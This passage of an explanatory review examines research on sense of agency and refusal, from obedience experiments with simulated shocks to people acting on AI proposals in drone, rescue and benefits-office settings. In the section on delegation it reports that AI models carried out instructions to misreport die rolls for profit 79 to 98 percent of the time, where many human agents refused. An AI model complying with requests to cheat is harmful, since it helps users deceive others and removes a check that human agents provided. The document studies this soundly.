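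In the part with time estimates, three-quarters of participants refused at least a tenth of the orders to shock, and only three people never refused. Fourteen people refused more than nine orders in ten, while five usually gave a shock even when told not to. The more often people gave shocks against orders, the more strongly they said they had wanted money or entertainment.

Many people obeyed some orders and refused others, so the researchers could compare the two within the same session. On average, participants judged the interval 61 milliseconds too short when they obeyed an order to shock and 57 milliseconds too short when they refused one. The time estimates therefore gave no sign that people regained a sense of agency by refusing.

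The researchers had also expected people with stronger binding to refuse more often, so refusals would correlate negatively with interval estimates. The correlation was 0.08 for standardised estimates and −0.24 for plain errors, and neither was significant.

The researchers did find one link in the predicted direction. People who obeyed more orders to shock gave longer standardised estimates (r = 0.45) after the researchers controlled for other kinds of obedience. This is odd, because not obeying an order to shock means refusing it. If refusals were almost unrelated to the estimates, obedience to those orders must have been too before the adjustment.

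Tricoche and colleagues also suggest that some participants used areas near the front of the brain to strengthen their sense of agency, which helped them to refuse. Activity in some of these areas correlated with refusals, at up to 0.65, but they found no correlation between the time estimates and activity in any region they examined. They linked brain activity to agency partly by comparing their scans with maps that a website generates from keywords such as "agency". Regions like these have many functions, so the scans don't show that a stronger sense of agency helped participants to refuse.

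### Officer cadets

Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, gave the same task to 53 Belgian officer cadets and compared them with the 56 civilians. Every cadet refused at least once, but cadets refused less often than civilians. In the part with time estimates, 62 percent of cadets refused at least a tenth of the orders to shock, compared with 75 percent of civilians. Cadets couldn't accept extra pay, so their earnings went to a charity of their choice, which may have given them a better reason to obey than the civilians had.

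Across both groups, interval estimates were about 46 milliseconds longer when people disobeyed than when they obeyed. On the usual reading, this means people felt less agency when they disobeyed. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the Bayesian analysis favoured it by only 1.4 to one, which is almost no evidence. The disobeyed trials also included those in which people gave a shock after being told not to, and these produced by far the longest estimates among the civilians.

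Standardised estimates suggested that the difference was mainly among cadets, though the Bayesian analysis gave some evidence against this. The researchers think that military training may make it harder for cadets to feel that a refusal is their own act. Resisting an order may also take effort, and some evidence suggests that binding is weaker when a task is demanding.

Comparing cadets with one another showed the opposite pattern, as those who refused more often gave shorter estimates, with a correlation of −0.43 for standardised estimates and −0.29 for plain errors. The two findings are compatible, because cadets with a stronger sense of agency might refuse more often even if refusing temporarily weakens it. Similarly, people who exercise often tend to have a slow pulse, even though exercise makes the pulse faster.

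This correlation is the best direct evidence that a weaker sense of agency goes with fewer refusals, but standardising the estimates may have exaggerated it. Each person's standardised estimates average zero over all their trials, so any correlation has to depend on some kinds of trial more than others. How far the average for one kind of trial is from zero depends on how common that kind is.

Suppose two people both estimate 400 milliseconds when they give a shock and 430 when they don't. One obeys all 120 orders, 80 of which are to give a shock, and has an average estimate of 410. The other refuses 70 of the 80 orders to shock, so gives ten shocks and has an average of 427.5. The first person's estimates for shocks are 10 milliseconds below their own average, and the second person's are 27.5 below theirs. The person who refuses more therefore appears to have a stronger sense of agency when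 giving shocks, even though both people gave the same estimates for each action.

This could also explain the 2024 correlation between obedience and longer estimates. Among the civilians, estimates were about 18 milliseconds shorter when people obeyed an order to shock than when they obeyed an order not to. If shocks lengthen estimates, as they seemed to in one of the 2018 experiments with commanders, the distortion would be in the opposite direction. Plain errors avoid the problem, and for those the cadets' correlation was weaker. A Bayesian analysis favoured it by only 1.7 to one.

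The table shows how refusals correlated with both measures in the four studies. If a weaker sense of agency reduces refusal, the correlations should be positive for responsibility and negative for time estimates.

| Study | Responsibility rating | Interval estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Caspar, 179 volunteers | 0.30 | Not reported |
| Caspar and colleagues, 144 Rwandan students | 0.27 | No reliable link, with over half the data lost |
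| Tricoche and colleagues, 56 civilians | Not significant | 0.08 (standardised), −0.24 (errors) |
| Tricoche and colleagues, 53 cadets | 0.29 and 0.31 (two parts of the session) | −0.43 (standardised), −0.29 (errors) |

The researchers found no significant difference between cadets and civilians in the relationship between time estimates and refusals, and concluded that the relationship was consistent across both groups. But with samples this small, the cadets' correlation of −0.43 and the civilians' correlation of 0.08 can easily fail to differ significantly. The civilians' results give little reason to think that the relationship holds for them.

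### Changing responsibility and counting refusals

Correlations can't show whether feeling responsible makes people refuse. For that, researchers have to change how responsible people feel and then count refusals.

In Harvey Tilker's *Socially responsible behavior as a function of observer responsibility and victim feedback* (1970), participants watched somebody else give shocks in a session modelled on Milgram's. They were most likely to protest or step in when Tilker made them fully responsible for the learner's welfare and let them both see and hear the learner. This fits the theory, but people who are put in charge of someone's welfare also acquire a duty to protect them and permission to interfere, so they might step in even if they feel no more agency than before.

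The Polish experiment in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* was also meant to raise responsibility, but the difference in refusals was small and could have been due to chance.

Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, produced a much larger effect. An experimenter told people to kill beetles, one at a time, in an electric coffee grinder. The beetles dropped into a hidden compartment and survived. In one of the two conditions, the experimenter also stressed that the decision was the participant's own. If people hesitated, he prodded them up to twice, and in both conditions he told them that he was responsible.

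In the first experiment, 22 of 23 people complied when the experimenter just gave the instructions, compared with 7 of 22 when he stressed their freedom to decide. In the second, 22 of 31 and 11 of 30 complied, respectively. Nearly everyone was willing to grind up beetles that were already dead, so most of those who refused presumably objected to the killing.

In the second experiment, people also rated how much they had contributed to the destruction and how responsible they felt. Those who had complied gave ratings close to the maximum, and rated themselves higher for live beetles than for dead beetles or coffee beans. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Götz and colleagues argue that these results are incompatible with Milgram's idea that obedient people hand responsibility to the authority.

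That is a fair reading of these ratings, but the comparison between conditions has a weakness. Most people who were told that the decision was theirs refused, so the few who still complied were probably unusual. They may have cared less about beetles or been more comfortable with their choice. Their ratings can't show how the reminder affected everyone else's feeling of responsibility before they decided. The reminder also made it clear that refusing was acceptable, which could be enough to explain the result. A benefits office might likewise get more rejections by telling staff that the decision is theirs, without making them feel that it is any more their own.

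Such reminders don't always work. In one version of the Rwandan study, the researchers explicitly told participants that they were free to decide, and this made no clear difference to refusals. But in the hospital, nobody refused until the researchers said that refusing was allowed. Perhaps the reminder matters most when people would like to refuse but think that refusing would spoil the study.

The 2022 study of people who relayed orders allows a looser comparison. Participants in the scanner passed on an average of 24.6 of the 30 orders to shock, so they blocked about 18 percent. In the similar 2021 scanner study, people who gave the shocks themselves disobeyed about 3 percent of their orders. Intermediaries also tended to rate their responsibility higher than agents under orders did in the earlier experiments. These differences fit the idea that responsibility encourages refusal, but the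 studies had different participants, and a minority of the intermediaries did all the blocking.

Other researchers used a weak electric current to reduce activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region above and behind the ear. People were then quicker to harm an avatar on command in a virtual version of Milgram's experiment. Caspar and colleagues cite this result in the Rwandan paper as evidence about the sense of agency. Tricoche and colleagues, including Caspar, cite it in the 2024 paper as evidence about taking the victim's perspective. Other studies have linked the region to both, so the experiment can't show which one explains the result. It also measured how fast people obeyed, and people who hesitate may still obey.

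### Which way the effect runs

If people who feel less agency do refuse less often, their weaker sense of agency might be the cause, or it might be a result of obeying. Another trait, such as how much they mind hurting others, might instead affect both their sense of agency and how often they refuse.

Obeying probably explains some of the correlation with responsibility ratings. Caspar and colleagues acknowledge in the Rwandan paper that people who had given more shocks may have played down their responsibility afterwards. Or the ratings might be accurate, because someone who disobeyed the experimenter 60 times made more of the decisions than someone who always obeyed, and could reasonably report more responsibility.

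The time estimates give less support to the idea that obeying weakens the sense of agency, because they were not longer when people obeyed than when they refused. Tricoche and colleagues point out that their participants were under orders throughout, so the whole session, including the refusals, may have felt coercive. If so, receiving orders may change the estimates whether or not people obey.

There is also some evidence for a common cause. In all four studies, people who refused more often also said more strongly that they had disobeyed for moral reasons, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6 in three of them. These answers aren't very informative, since people who have refused many times are bound to look for a good reason. A questionnaire from the 2021 experiment is better evidence, because Caspar's volunteers completed it beforehand and their refusals can't have influenced their answers.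 Those who attached less moral importance to authority refused more often (r = −0.26). If such people also tend to feel more responsible for whatever they do, responsibility and refusal would be correlated even if feeling responsible never influenced a decision.

A weak sense of agency could still reduce refusal. Researchers usually measure it after each decision, but when people receive 80 orders to shock, the feeling left by one trial could influence the next. Researchers could test this with existing data by checking whether people are less likely to refuse an order just after an unusually long time estimate. In a similar analysis in 2024, Tricoche and colleagues tested whether people's brain responses to the outcome of one trial predicted what they did on the next, and found nothing significant.

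A new experiment could provide stronger evidence by changing the sense of agency before anyone receives an order. Some participants might practise with a button that always produced a tone, and others with one that worked only half the time. The researchers would check that the second group felt less control, then give everyone buttons that always worked and the same orders, pay and freedom to refuse. If the second group refused less often, and still believed the shocks were real, it would be hard to explain the difference by permission, duty or moral character.

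## Acting on an AI's proposal, 2023 to 2026

An official who rejects an AI's draft is turning down a proposal, whereas people who refused to give shocks were disobeying an order. A few research groups have studied what people feel and do when they act on such proposals. In three Belgian experiments, people rated themselves as somewhat less responsible when an AI helped them, but there is little sign that their time estimates changed. In other experiments, people often gave up their own judgement when a machine disagreed with them, but the researchers did not test whether a weaker sense of agency was the reason.

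### Drone operators with an AI adviser

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), a pilot study, Salatino, Prével and colleagues had 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators. Each trial showed a grid on which each grey cell stood for ten allied soldiers and a white cell, if present, stood for an enemy. Participants decided whether to attack. Five allies would die if they left an enemy alone, while attacking would kill the enemy but might also kill any allies nearby.

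On the hard trials, an attack endangered 10, 20 or 30 allies, with a 10 to 50 percent probability of killing them. With 20 allies at 40 percent, an attack would kill eight on average, so holding fire was the better choice. At 20 percent it would kill four, so attacking was better. The remaining trials had either no enemy or no ally in danger.

Participants could always click on the enemy to see which allies were within range. In one block of trials, they had no other help. In another, the system also showed the risk to allies on a coloured scale. In a third, it recommended whichever choice, attacking or not, would lead to fewer allied deaths on average. Participants were not told how the recommendation was calculated.

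After choosing, participants pressed the same key again to confirm, or the other key to change their minds. A tone followed, and they estimated the delay. At the end of each block they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100.

| Help from the system | Responsibility rating | The same rating on a scale from 0 to 100 | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
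| Range only | 84 | 92 | 94.1% |
| Range and risk | 72 | 86 | 92.6% |
| Range and recommendation | 59 | 79 | 95.8% |

Participants felt less responsible with either kind of extra help than without it, so information about risk was enough to lower the ratings. The difference between the two kinds was not significant (p = 0.065), so the pilot does not show that a recommendation lowers them further.

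The drop was also modest compared with the effect of orders. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings fell from 92 to 79 with a recommendation. In the second 2016 experiment on orders, they fell from 87 to 35. The tasks and participants differed too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large. People who receive a recommendation apparently still regard the decision as mostly theirs.

Even the modest fall in ratings has less worrying explanations. Participants gave one rating per block and could see that the help had changed, which may have encouraged them to give a different rating each time. The lower ratings may also have been accurate, since the system had done some of the deciding.

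The amount of help had no significant effect on the number of attacks (p = 0.07), although the researchers had expected people who felt less responsible to attack more often. Participants made slightly better choices with a recommendation than with the risk scale. But the recommendations were sound, so the pilot couldn't show whether people who feel less responsible are worse at rejecting bad ones.

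Time estimates did not change with the level of help. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the three levels may have been too similar to affect an indirect measure. Or the measure may have targeted the wrong moment. Participants always made the choice and pressed the key twice, so the link between the second press and the tone was the same throughout. In the 2012 autopilot experiment, by contrast, the machine took over whole steps of the task. The pilot study's results resemble the pattern Kong later predicted for AI suggestions, with lower ratings for the decision and no change in measures tied to the outcome. However, the cadets rated their responsibility, not whether the decision had originated with them.

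Binding did differ between types of trial. Participants judged the interval about 119 milliseconds too short on hard trials and about 146 too short on the others, which would normally suggest less agency over the hard decisions. Salatino and colleagues admit a flaw in this comparison. Their program used delays of 200, 500 and 800 milliseconds equally often within each block, but not necessarily within each type of trial, and they subtracted every estimate from 500, whatever the real delay. If the hard trials included more long delays, binding would have looked weaker on them even if participants felt no less agency. The flaw does not affect the comparison between levels of help, because each level had its own block.

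The same group's follow-up, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), gave cadets a similar task with an aggressive AI, a conservative AI or no AI. The AI's advice influenced their decisions on the hard trials. Binding was stronger on those trials, the reverse of the pilot's result, so the earlier difference may well have come from the flaw or from chance.

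Responsibility ratings fell with both AIs. If people had only wanted to distance themselves from killing, one would expect ratings to fall mainly with the aggressive AI. Similarly, in the 2016 experiments on orders, time estimates grew longer whether or not the order was to do harm.

A third experiment from the group added time pressure. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. Participants saw the result of each decision, then rated their responsibility for it on a scale from −100 to 100. Ratings averaged 75 without an AI and 69 with one. They averaged 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4, and time pressure mattered most on the morally hard trials.

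These differences are small, equivalent to about three points and one point on a scale from 0 to 100. This may be because participants rated each decision separately, so they had less opportunity to compare whole blocks. It may also be because the AI gave its advice only after they had reviewed the scenario, when many must already have had a view. If so, officials who read the file before the draft might keep more of their sense of responsibility than those who read the draft first.

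Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely too heavily on the AI. They interpret the lower ratings as support for this, but the ratings can't show that it happened. The paper's only reported effect on decisions is that people attacked more on some types of trial than on others, which would be true with or without an AI.

### Confirming or vetoing a choice

The cadets chose for themselves, with or without advice, but in the benefits office the system chooses first. *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) compared these two arrangements in an online simulation with 428 people. Some participants chose after receiving an expert's recommendation. Others saw a choice the expert had already made and could let it stand or veto it and pick something else. Everyone made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI.

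In one version, participants had to shoot down a terrorist's drone over one of three places, knowing how many people were at each and how likely they were to die. In the other, they had to choose where to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. They had 30 seconds for each decision. The researchers had picked problems that divided people in earlier tests, and neither expert ever gave clearly bad advice.

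Afterwards, participants rated how morally responsible they held themselves and others, from 1 to 7. Their ratings of themselves were about the same in both arrangements, and about the same with a human as with an AI. On average, they rated the human expert 4.4 and the AI only 2.6, but they rated the AI's programmer 3.7 and its seller 3.8.

Participants with a veto did not rate themselves less responsible than those with a recommendation, which is evidence against the idea that people feel a decision is less their own when somebody else has made it first. But during training the researchers had told everyone that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome, which may have pushed all the ratings towards the same level. Every participant also had an expert, so the study can't show whether having one reduces felt responsibility.

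Participants rejected many of the experts' choices:

| Decision | Rejected the human expert's choice | Rejected the AI's choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 52% |
| Second | 49% | 55% |
| Third | 46% | 39% |
| Fourth | 43% | 38% |

Rejecting a proposal is evidently not difficult in itself. These participants could see the alternatives and the relevant numbers, no option was obviously right, and they lost almost nothing by saying no. They accepted more of the later proposals, especially the AI's. They might have been starting to form a habit of accepting, but four decisions are too few to tell, and some problems may have had more attractive proposals than others.

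The rejection rate did not differ significantly between recommendation and veto (p = 0.068). This is weak evidence that the arrangement makes no difference, because the confidence interval includes a rough doubling of the odds of rejection under one arrangement.

### Specifying what happens

Didion and colleagues asked people playing the ghost game to rate, from 0 to 4 after every 18 trials, whether they had caused the movement. People mostly said they had if they chose its direction, but not if they pressed the space bar and let the computer choose. With the space bar, ratings were low whether the ghost won or lost points.

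Pressing the space bar is more like an official's approval of a draft than choosing a direction is, because the person starts an action that the computer has selected. Someone who presses the left arrow decides what should happen and leaves the computer to carry it out. If the similarity to approval is the important one, officials might mostly deny having caused the outcomes they approve, even though nothing would have happened without them.

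The comparison is imperfect, however, because the official can read the letter before approving it, while people who pressed the space bar didn't know which way the ghost would go. Those who pressed an arrow had selected the direction and known it in advance, so the experiment can't show which of the two made them feel they had caused the movement. If it was selecting the direction, the official is like someone pressing the space bar, whether or not they read the letter. If it was knowing the direction, that is true only of an official who approves the letter unread, and one who reads it first is more like someone pressing an arrow.

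A new version of the game could separate these explanations. The computer would first display "left" or "right", and participants would press one key to go ahead or another to stop. They would know the outcome without having specified it.

An earlier experiment by Didion and colleagues, with 35 people in the analysis, helps explain what their time estimates measured. Participants pressed the space bar or an arrow key and heard a beep. The computer then spoke a direction, either its own choice or the participant's, and a square moved that way. After the researchers again corrected for the length of the interval, the estimates were short for the interval between the key press and the beep, about average for the one between the beep and the voice, and long for the one between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to these estimates.

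The ghost game had no beep, and the short interval was the one before the voice. Didion and colleagues interpret this as a feeling of agency over the computer's response. But the two experiments together suggest that binding occurred between the keypress and whatever came directly after it, much as in the human chains of command that Pfister and colleagues studied. For the official, what comes directly after the keypress might be the case vanishing from the screen, but it would not be the end of the claimant's payments.

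Didion and colleagues also describe a 2011 experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people shared a task with a computer. Participants judged that they had caused the outcome when the researchers told them so, but they did not show the binding that the same researchers had found between human partners. So it may be fairly easy to change what people say about authorship. An organization that repeatedly tells its staff that the decisions are theirs might get them to agree without changing what they feel when they press the button.

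Didion and colleagues recommend that designers make people pause and reflect on their responsibility when they instruct a computer. The idea is sensible, but neither experiment tested it. In the ghost game, participants' judgements differed depending on whether they had chosen the direction, even without a pause.

### When a machine disagrees

Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, propose that officials in military and rescue work decide before consulting an AI, to give them a larger part in the decision. They worry that people who supervise an AI will become "moral scapegoats" for mistakes they could hardly have noticed. In their example, an AI decides to bring down a terrorist's drone in a park because few people are there. The supervisor, short of time, lets the decision stand, and a kindergarten turns out to have been holding a party there. They argue that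 if the person chose the place first and the AI only raised objections, the final choice would more clearly be the person's own.

The proposal assumes that people will stand by their first decision when they have good reason to. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested how people respond when a machine disagrees with a decision they have already made in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether it had shown enemies or civilians and rate their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, then participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told them that it could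 be wrong and that the decisions were theirs.

| | In the laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Making the first decision did not protect people from bad advice. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Online, people changed their answer in 65 percent of cases when a machine without a human form disagreed through a text box, and in 68 percent when an animated humanoid disagreed aloud. A plain message on an official's screen might be almost as persuasive as a talking robot.

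But the participants had little evidence to rely on. Although they could study the image for as long as they liked, they had seen its mark for less than a second and could not check it again. Their initial confidence averaged only about 55 percent, and those who gave way to the AI had been less confident than those who did not (49 against 66 percent in the laboratory). An official can reopen the file, and is probably harder to sway when the file is clear.

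Holbrook and colleagues measured confidence and trust but not sense of agency, and trust alone explains much of the behaviour. Online participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were, and those who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to change their answer. Following an adviser you believe to be better than you is quite reasonable. The participants were mistaken about the robot's ability, and people can make that mistake while feeling fully in charge of the decision. They were also less likely to change their answer when they had first identified the people in the image as civilians, so the possible victims still influenced their decisions.

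Advice can also change what people think is right. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. They then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After written advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

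The percentages for robots and humans were almost identical, but with only 21 people in one group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. It also had no group that answered three times without advice, and some people change their minds whenever they are asked again. Wolff's doctoral dissertation offers some support for the idea that it makes no difference who gives the advice. In that research, advice from an AI and from a person influenced moral decisions to a similar extent, in both extreme and everyday dilemmas.

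The evidence on binding is less consistent. Woolford and Suzuki note that earlier experiments often found weaker binding when people shared a task with a computer or robot than when they shared it with a person, although Woolford and Suzuki found no such difference themselves. They suspect that binding depends on how well people can predict their partner's movements. If so, we can infer little from the earlier results about advice, which involves no shared movement.

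### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied what people do when a machine acts for them. They did not measure sense of agency. In the first study, 597 people rolled a die ten times in private and earned more money for higher reported numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others instructed a machine to report them. The methods of instruction differed in how explicitly participants had to ask the machine to lie.

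| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Directly | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In a second study, participants could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues argue that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the dishonest act, because they can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest.

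This fits the idea that people behave worse when they feel less like the author of an act, but isn't direct evidence for it. A dial with a setting for profit may suggest that profit is a legitimate aim. The results held when the researchers changed the labels, but the new labels still included an option to put profit first.

Someone who sets the dial gives a vague instruction and never has to look at the lie. A draft letter, by contrast, states exactly what will happen to the claimant, so an official who approves it can less easily deny what they are doing than one who only told a system to "prioritise savings". This applies only if the official reads the draft.

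In another part of the research, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, which other people and four AI models then carried out. Participants did not clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from humans. But when an instruction called for full cheating, many of the human agents refused and reported the die rolls honestly, even though they would have earned more by complying. One of the models complied 79 percent of the time and the other three 98 percent. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instruction reduced the models' compliance the most. Newer models have since replaced all four and may behave differently.

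If a benefits agency replaces the clerks who used to draft letters with a system that rarely objects, it loses people who might have refused to write a bad letter. The approving official may then be the only person left who can stop the letter. This would be a problem even if approving letters didn't affect the official's sense of agency.

People may also turn to an AI partly because they want less responsibility. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give somebody else gave less than those who did not. People who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve the AI, as were those who thought it bore more responsibility. Since participants chose whether to use the AI, the smaller gifts don't show that using it made them less generous. Some may have decided to give less and then looked for a comfortable way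 to do it. An official usually can't choose whether to use the AI, because the agency has already decided that the system will write the draft.

Tolmeijer and colleagues cite related earlier research in which people who felt more responsible for an algorithm's results were less likely to use it. Perhaps people who feel responsible check a system's proposals more and accept fewer of them, but choosing not to use a system is different from rejecting one of its proposals.

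None of the experiments described here compared how often people refuse to approve an AI's draft with how often they refuse to obey a person. Tolmeijer and colleagues counted rejections in a simulation where nobody gave orders, and the shock experiments counted refusals of orders without an AI proposing anything. Comparing the rates across these studies would be meaningless, because turning down one of three reasonable rescue plans has little in common with defying an experimenter's order to hurt somebody.

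### How official work differs from these tasks

Officials handle far more decisions than study participants do. Holbrook's participants made 12 and Tolmeijer's made eight. An official who approves 200 drafts in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Nevada expects its referees to spend 10 to 30 minutes checking a ruling, which allows 16 to 48 checks in the same day. An official approving 200 a day can't examine most of them properly, however strongly they feel that the decisions are theirs.

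Research suggests that an official who reviews drafts under time pressure is likely to miss mistakes. In a 2024 study by Tatasciore and Loft, which Salatino and colleagues describe, people accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They detected fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. In a 1993 experiment cited in the drone pilot study, people also missed many failures of a system that was usually reliable. A good drafting system would create the same difficulty. If nine drafts in ten are right, about 20 of every 200 are wrong, and the official has to find them among the 180 that deserve approval.

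Habit could also change what the official feels. The ratings in the drone experiments came from people who were new to the task and knew that researchers were interested in their decisions. After a year of approving drafts, an official might feel almost nothing when pressing the button, or might see the system as a tool that carries out their work. The experiments were too short to show which is more likely.

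The effects of an official's decision also come later and are harder to see than those in the time-pressure experiment, where participants saw a picture of the outcome straight after each decision. An official might stop a payment due the following week. That delay is much longer than the few seconds over which researchers have found binding, and the official may never learn what happened to the claimant. Holbrook's task was more realistic in this respect, because participants never found out whether they had been right.

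Any feedback the official gets is likely to be one-sided. A claimant who wrongly loses a benefit may appeal, but one who wrongly keeps it has no reason to complain. If appeals go to a different office, the official might not hear about either mistake. But a manager can easily see how many drafts each official has rejected.

Rejecting a proposal can also take more effort for an official than it did in these experiments. In the pilot, participants changed a decision by pressing another key, and in Tolmeijer's simulation they vetoed a proposal by picking one of the other places on the map. An official who rejects a draft may have to explain why, as Home Office staff do, and then work through the case again, while approving the draft finishes the job.

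A rough calculation shows how much a drop in felt responsibility could matter. Suppose an official rejects a draft when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by how heavily a wrong decision would weigh on them, exceeds the trouble of rejecting it. Suppose also that this weight is proportional to felt responsibility, measured in the pilot on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the trouble of rejecting a draft is a tenth of the weight at 100. An official at 92, the level without extra help, would reject any draft with more than an 11 percent chance of being wrong. At 79, the level with a recommendation, the threshold would be 13 percent. If felt responsibility stayed at 92 but rejecting became twice as much trouble, the threshold would be 22 percent.

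Real officials don't follow a formula, and nobody knows whether a responsibility rating works as a weight in this way. But if the effect on felt responsibility is about as large as in the pilot, a rule that makes officials justify every rejection could easily reduce rejections more than feeling less responsible does.
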